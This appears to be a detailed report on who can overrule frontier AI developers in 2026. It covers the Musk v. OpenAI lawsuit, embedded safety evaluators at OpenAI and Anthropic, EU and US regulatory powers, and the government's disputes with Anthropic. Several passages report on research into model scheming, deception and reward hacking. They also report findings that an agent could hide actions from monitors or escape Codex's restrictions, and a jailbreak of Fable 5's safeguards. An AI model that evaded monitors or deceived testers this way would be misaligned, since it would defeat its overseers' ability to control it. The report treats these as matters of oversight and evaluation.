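A charity has no shareholders to sue on its behalf. In most American states, the attorney general enforces a charity's purpose on the public's behalf, and the charity's directors can usually sue too. Donors generally cannot, unless they attached enforceable conditions to their gifts. These limits protect charities from lawsuits by anyone who dislikes their decisions, but they leave much of the enforcement to an official who may be busy or may prefer to negotiate, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did over OpenAI's restructuring.

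Elon Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's purpose. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and argued that the money came with a charitable purpose that OpenAI had abandoned. His federal lawsuit began on 5 August 2024, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. Three claims reached the jury in 2026: that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk wanted $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled on the Merits*.

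After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so that claim could succeed only if the harm came after August 2021. He had two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so the harm had to come after August 2022. For his claim against Microsoft, it had to come after November 2021. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the jurors placed any harm before those dates.

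The jury was only advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made the final decision. She accepted the verdict the same day, 18 May 2026, and dismissed the claims. She said so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so that question was still open after 21 months of litigation. The time limits make it hard to challenge a gradual change of mission, because a donor who sues at the first sign of change may have little harm to show, while one who waits for proof may miss the deadline.

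Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact, which appeal courts are reluctant to revisit. It is unclear whether he has filed. An appeal that xAI brought to the same court that summer concerns a separate claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets about data centres.

### Can a court act before the model is released?

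| Proceeding | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Section 225 case, from complaint to trial | 90 days or less |
| TransPerfect, from petition to the decision to order a sale | Nearly 15 months |
| Musk v. OpenAI, from complaint to verdict | 21 months |
| TransPerfect, from petition to final appeal | Almost 4 years |

Decisions at AI companies take days or weeks. The dispute over Altman's dismissal lasted five days. If a release is due next week, even a section 225 trial would come too late. To stop it, the objectors would need an interim injunction, a temporary order that applies until the judge decides the case.

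A judge can issue an emergency injunction within days, sometimes within hours. The claimant normally has to show that she is likely to win, that without the injunction she would suffer harm that money could not repair, and that this harm outweighs the harm the injunction would do to the other side. An injunction could bar the company from releasing the model, removing a director or destroying records. A ban on release would make the company wait while the dispute continued, when it could otherwise have gone ahead. Executives who ignored the injunction would risk punishment for contempt.

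But an injunction only protects a legal right the claimant already has, so an evaluator with only an advisory role could not obtain one. Federal courts also normally require a claimant to put up security in case the injunction turns out to be wrong, and the security for delaying a frontier model could be enormous. An order comes too late if the company has already published the weights.

A court's refusal to grant an injunction can be nearly as decisive as an order. Musk asked for an injunction against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit in late November 2024. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused it in March 2025 but offered an early trial, which Musk's lawyer said he would accept, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, six months before the trial opened. By then Musk was asking the court to undo a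 transaction that investors and two attorneys general had relied on.

Judges would also find some of these disputes much easier than others. To decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, a judge would have to choose between expert witnesses who disagree for the same reasons as the directors. She could appoint her own expert, and might need one if California wins the court-ordered changes it seeks in its November 2026 suit against OpenAI. Judges are more used to contract disputes. If OpenAI released a model against its safety committee's orders, a judge could ask whether the committee had the right to halt the release and had validly used it. She would not have to decide whether the model was dangerous, and might be able to rule within days if the unpublished contract is clear.

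## What happens when an outside evaluator disagrees with the company?

Courts can seldom help an evaluator who thinks a model is dangerous, so her options depend mostly on her contract with the company. Under most earlier contracts, evaluators tested a model from outside the company, shortly before its release. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with access to unreleased models, records and staff. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, and Anthropic has named one. These arrangements should make dangers easier to find and report, but they do not appear to give any evaluator the right to stop anything.

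### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei made his pledge on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and how well its models were aligned, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Anthropic said they would have access comparable to an employee's, letting them observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Amodei also wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

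Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this by giving its evaluators "employee-like access." A few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them too. In the principles it published that month, OpenAI also asks evaluators to give a company time to fix problems before publishing their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers commonly do the same, because attackers can exploit a published weakness until someone repairs it. But the delay also gives the company some control over when bad news comes out.

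On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord lists four safety measures, including independent evaluation. According to the Associated Press, it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

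The accord does not specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews, so a company could probably satisfy it with a narrow review by a firm it chooses. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This commits it to having the controls assessed, but not to acting on the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does not answer her question.

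### The argument over who controls the text

AI companies have had a good deal of control over what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public one. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's safety tests.

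The September pledges seemed to end this practice, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Proposals to prevent this included having a company employee watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from simultaneously working at another. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

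Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

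These replies are narrower than the September pledges. Approving a new firm's report is editorial control, even if Anthropic means it to be temporary. OpenAI's position lets it remove a crucial paragraph without approving the rest. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Companies have real secrets to protect, but the same information may be needed to judge a model's danger. For example, to show that a training method rewards deception, an evaluator might have to describe the method, which a competitor could then copy. A rule that allows redactions only for genuine secrets would therefore still let a company acting in good faith remove some of the most important evidence against it.

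### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, during these negotiations, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment, and Tomek Korbak, who was on the safety team. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, when they investigated the Hugging Face attack.

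OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three fired employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Some of this involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Press reports did not identify the information or the organisation, and The Free Press Journal notes that the Journal did not connect the dismissals to Korbak's work on the attack.

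The researchers have focused on what evaluators were allowed to see. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Balesni wrote that he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access the week he left. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. Before they were dismissed, the three wrote to OpenAI's directors asking for independent safety audits, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's account of the Journal's reporting. They also warned that AI companies might lose the ability to observe how their models reason. OpenAI told the Journal that it fully agreed with the letter's recommendations.

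The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's concerns how the researchers handled information and the researchers' concerns how little information evaluators were getting. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three allegedly shared. Either way, Mowshowitz expects the episode to discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. That would be a serious loss, because employees often know what an evaluator should look for.

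### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. The agreements vary considerably in scope.

Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke it to do so, whether it has done so while OpenAI's staff were using it, and whether its written reasoning would reveal the attempt. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

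*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, to spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from past training and testing. They want to know whether the company's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The two organisations intend to follow this with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

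METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It can study saved versions of the model, transcripts and records of misbehaviour, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR may also assess OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models, if the two agree on the scope.

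Goodfire studies how AI models work internally. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, and will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but its role at OpenAI is closer to a consultant's than an overseer's.

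Transluce is accepting no payment, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The general rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods.

### How far this is from an employee's access

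Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

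An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly to an evaluator would have to be on the approved list already, or accept that OpenAI would learn of the contact. The company says evaluators can ask to speak with people who are not on the list, but that doesn't help someone who needs to remain anonymous.

Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Amodei's pledge had made that check central to an embedded evaluator's job, and Altman had promised to match the pledge. An evaluator could complete any of the four assessments without discovering that the company had skipped a required review.

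OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessments, says the evaluators have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Korbak calls Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon quietly. He is right that current access falls well short of the promise, but whether OpenAI has abandoned it will be clearer once the terms of the 2027 assessments are public.

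The agreements are also short, lasting six weeks. A company that knows when its evaluators will leave can postpone a risky experiment until afterwards. Even if it doesn't delay anything deliberately, its most dangerous model may not be ready before they leave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which GovAI published in September, recommended continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every quarter.

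### Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced this in September, the two sides had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings, so the announcement gives little indication of who would prevail if they disagreed.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition.

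An Accenture executive who receives a damaging draft will know that it could upset a partner in a much larger business. This conflict of interest does not mean that Faculty's staff will hide anything, and accounting firms also take money from the companies they audit. But Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Anthropic's right to approve reports by new evaluators would make Faculty's reports harder to trust if it applies to them.

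Anthropic was also discussing assessments that nonprofits would fund themselves. METR has already worked this way, evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had final approval. METR assessed only whether Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, and stated that its summary did not cover the model's alignment.

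### Where an unwelcome finding goes

Suppose Transluce's staff discover that a model OpenAI uses only internally lies to its testers, and that OpenAI's own tests missed this. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce couldn't publish this result anyway, because its agreement bars it from publishing results about internal-only models.

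The unredacted findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement. Transluce's report would give Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano a written warning from people who do not work for Altman. If the warning also reached the company's directors, they would find it harder to argue later that they had not known of the danger.

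But the terms Transluce has described do not require the committee to act or OpenAI to pause while the committee reads the report, so training and internal use continue by default. A separate procedure, which could restore redacted text but could not stop a training run, lets Transluce take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee if that route fails.

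The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also has a perverse effect. If a finding is bad enough to persuade OpenAI not to release a model, the public may never learn why. Results about released models are easier to publish.

Apollo can publish a claim from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off during a training run. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

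| Situation | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|
| Transluce finds deception in a released model | The finding, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce finds deception in an internal-only model | No results about that model; the committee receives them in full |
| An employee tells Apollo of a problem, and OpenAI confirms it | The problem, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| An employee tells Apollo of a problem that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish | That OpenAI declined, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |
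| OpenAI's redactions remove important evidence | How the redactions affect the conclusions |

Apollo's right to report a refusal makes it harder for OpenAI to stay silent, because journalists, investors or an attorney general could ask what it had declined to confirm. But readers could not tell whether OpenAI had refused because the engineer was wrong, because she was right, or because any answer would reveal a secret. Apollo's terms also forbid redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. This protection is useful, but a company can nearly always find another reason to call a damaging document confidential.

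*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which Apollo Research published before signing with OpenAI, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in developers' decisions. Nothing known about the November agreements removes that concern. The evaluators still have to persuade Altman, the committee or the public.

### What happened to earlier findings

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found that an agent could have hidden hundreds of its actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for agents running in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to escape security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

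The public received a broad summary of OpenAI's 61-page report on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it redacted. By the time the summary came out, OpenAI had told the evaluators that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

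In this case OpenAI accepted the criticism and acted on it, so nobody had to be overruled. Keeping the details private made sense while agents or attackers might have used them. But outsiders still have only OpenAI's word that the repairs work. A second visit would settle whether they do, and the monitoring assessment that OpenAI and METR are now discussing would be an obvious opportunity for one.

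The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an evaluator can depend on the company's goodwill. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but ended up spending six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

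OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report and commented on the draft. In response, the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI had eventually given them. They also admitted that some of their decisions in writing and redacting the report reflected a fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future accidents.

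That admission is probably the best evidence of how the balance of power works. The researchers knew that their access was voluntary and that other companies would be watching how they used it, so OpenAI did not need to threaten anyone. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Evaluators can also dispute a company's reasoning but accept its conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, but agreed that the risk was low. Such a disagreement gives no one an immediate reason to halt a model. But a faulty method that produces the right answer about a fairly safe model can still produce the wrong answer about a later, more dangerous one, so an overseer who waits until she disagrees with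 the conclusion might object too late.

An evaluator's remaining option is to withhold its verdict. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A refusal can embarrass a company that wants an outsider's approval. But no rule required Apollo's assessment before the release, so Anthropic could go ahead.

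### Would an audit law change the result?

A law could at least make audits mandatory. If it also specified the auditor's access and protected her from dismissal, she would have less reason to soften a report in the hope of being invited back. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals for outside assessment from legislators, government officials and companies. Some would give an auditor much less power than the word "audit" might suggest.

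Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate could use it as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage to property. A developer that failed to get a certificate could still release the model, but would not have that defence. Its incentive to resolve a disagreement with the certifier would therefore depend on how likely it thought a lawsuit was.

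AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. This could help with conflicts of interest like Accenture's, depending on how strictly the state policed them. But registering auditors does not determine what a company must do when an honest auditor finds that its model is unsafe.

Under either bill as introduced, a company could release a model the day after receiving an adverse audit report. To prevent that, a law would have to make release conditional on passing the audit, or give the auditor or a regulator the right to halt it. Otherwise, an audit law would mainly give better evidence to people who already have the power to act, such as directors, judges and attorneys general.

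## When can a government overrule an AI developer?

The laws that apply to AI give government officials four main powers over developers: to demand information, impose fines, block or withdraw a model, and pressure a company through laws about government purchasing, exports or emergencies.

| Power | Law, and who uses it | Legal test | The company's appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92: European Commission | The Commission needs it to check compliance or investigate a serious risk | EU courts |
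| Fine | EU AI Act, Article 101: European Commission | Intentional or negligent breach | EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or raise the fine |
| Fine | California's SB 53: state attorney general | A breach proved in a civil case | State appeal courts |
| Withdraw a model | EU AI Act, Article 93: European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | EU courts |
| Restrict exports | Export Control Reform Act: Commerce Department | National security or foreign policy | Mostly within the department |
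| Exclude a supplier | 10 U.S.C. § 3252: Secretary of War | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Federal district court |
| Exclude a supplier | 41 U.S.C. § 4713: head of a federal agency | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | Federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Compel supply | Defense Production Act: president | The contract is needed for national defence | Federal courts |

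### What the European Commission can order

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office. National regulators cannot enforce them in its place. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

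Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new model gives criminals real help with hacking, perhaps because its advisory panel of independent scientists has sent a formal alert. The Commission can first demand the developer's documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer must then provide access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. The Commission's evaluators therefore have a right to see the model, while the evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can see it only by agreement.

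If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's sale, or to withdraw or recall the model, and the Act doesn't make these requests depend on such a concern. To have a model withdrawn, the Commission has to show that the step is necessary and appropriate, and a judge would also ask whether a milder measure would have worked. All of these are called requests in Article 93, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

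Deadlock favours the developer at first, because it doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model and can keep the model on the market during an investigation. Before requesting any action, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and may make the developer's offers binding. The Act sets no deadline for this dialogue. The advantage shifts to the Commission once it makes a formal decision, because suing in the EU's General Court does not suspend the decision. The developer would have to persuade a judge separately to suspend it.

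A developer can also avoid the Act by keeping a model out of Europe. The Act mostly doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so the Commission would have struggled to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of its new powers. By late November 2026 it had held them for less than four months, and its demands for documents can stay confidential.

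China has gone further than the EU. Since 2023 it has required companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion to submit a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can order a company to suspend its service.

### What American law allows before a release

No US federal law requires a developer to get approval for a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary review. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the planned process in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Federal agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government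 access to it for up to 30 days, then release it to "trusted partners" chosen with officials before releasing it more widely.

The order specifies no penalty for a developer that declines or that releases a model against officials' advice. The main consequence might be commercial, since Levi and colleagues think companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts. The review is about hacking, so an evaluator's finding that a model helped with biological weapons would not by itself trigger it.

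The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot use it to block a release, but they can still use powers that Congress gave them in other laws.

In California, SB 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't let him stop a release. A developer that published a weak framework and followed it would have kept its commitments, though Bonta could still try other laws, as he has in his suit against OpenAI.

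The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have asked a judge to enforce the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

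Either state's law could end up in court. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, which he regards as an obstacle to a single national policy.

Members of Congress disagree about what a national policy should contain. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that refused to take part could not legally release an advanced model, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it violated that ban. As introduced, the bill does not require models to pass the tests, so a company could still release one that had done badly. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from the same month, would let AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal rules, and would not give anyone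 the right to stop a release.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the government used a separate export-control order to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. It disabled both models on 12 June 2026 because of the export-control order, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

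Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the order required Anthropic to suspend all use of the models by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, including Americans, presumably because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality.

The Commerce Department's authority presumably came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict exports for national security or foreign policy reasons. Export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. People who knowingly break the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, so few executives would tell their engineers to keep a model running against such an order.

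An appeal would have been difficult because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have appealed within the department, or argued in court that officials had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded their powers. It negotiated with the department instead.

The evidence against Fable 5 came from a "trusted partner" of the government, which Gold identifies as Amazon. The partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Amazon develops its own models, but it is also an investor in Anthropic, so its report is hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint. If Anthropic was right about the other models,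 though, the same reasoning would have justified suspending them too.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His use of "approve" is striking because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

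Neither Lutnick in his post nor Anthropic in its statement explained what had changed in the model or what test it had passed, so it is difficult to tell whether the 18 days made Fable safer or only gave officials time to become convinced it was safe enough. The suspension was quick, and no judge took part in imposing or ending it.

It may also have affected OpenAI. That month the White House asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full launch, but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". Sam Altman wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". As far as is known, OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but a request carries more weight when the government has just acted against a competitor without asking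 first.

### The Department of War's demand

Earlier in 2026, the government had pressed Anthropic in the opposite direction. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted the company to remove limits on how the military could use Claude. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute.

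American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

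The decision rested with Amodei and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, who met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. His position rests on the serious principle that in a democracy, elected leaders and the law decide how the armed forces fight. A contractor whose product is embedded in military systems could gain a good deal of influence over those decisions. Anthropic answered that it accepted the department's authority over military decisions and was declining to sell its product for two purposes.

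Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and the department's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security. It is unclear whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model on terms it has never offered, and Hegseth did not try to use it that way.

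Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a risk and banned all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even activity unrelated to defence.

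The formal designations came on 4 March, in separate letters under two statutes. That morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had written the memo in which he called the company an unacceptable threat.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because the two statutes have different appeal routes. On 9 March it challenged the section 3252 designation and the orders from Trump and Hegseth in Lin's court in California. The same day it asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the section 4713 designation.

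Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. She wrote that if the department had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The D.C. Circuit refused a similar request on 8 April. Its judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic was therefore subject to only one of the two designations while both cases continued.

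On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing, and had misused section 3252. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and its claims against agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, that had taken no action or only interim steps. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still buy its AI from another company.

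Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains the majority's reasoning.

| Question | Judge Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Did officials retaliate against speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract term |
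| Was Anthropic entitled to a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Did officials justify rejecting milder measures? | No | Yes, Hegseth could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation stands |

The difference over intent comes largely from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, while Section 4713 concerns "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that a supplier can manipulate a product without meaning any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" show that Congress had sabotage and deception in mind.

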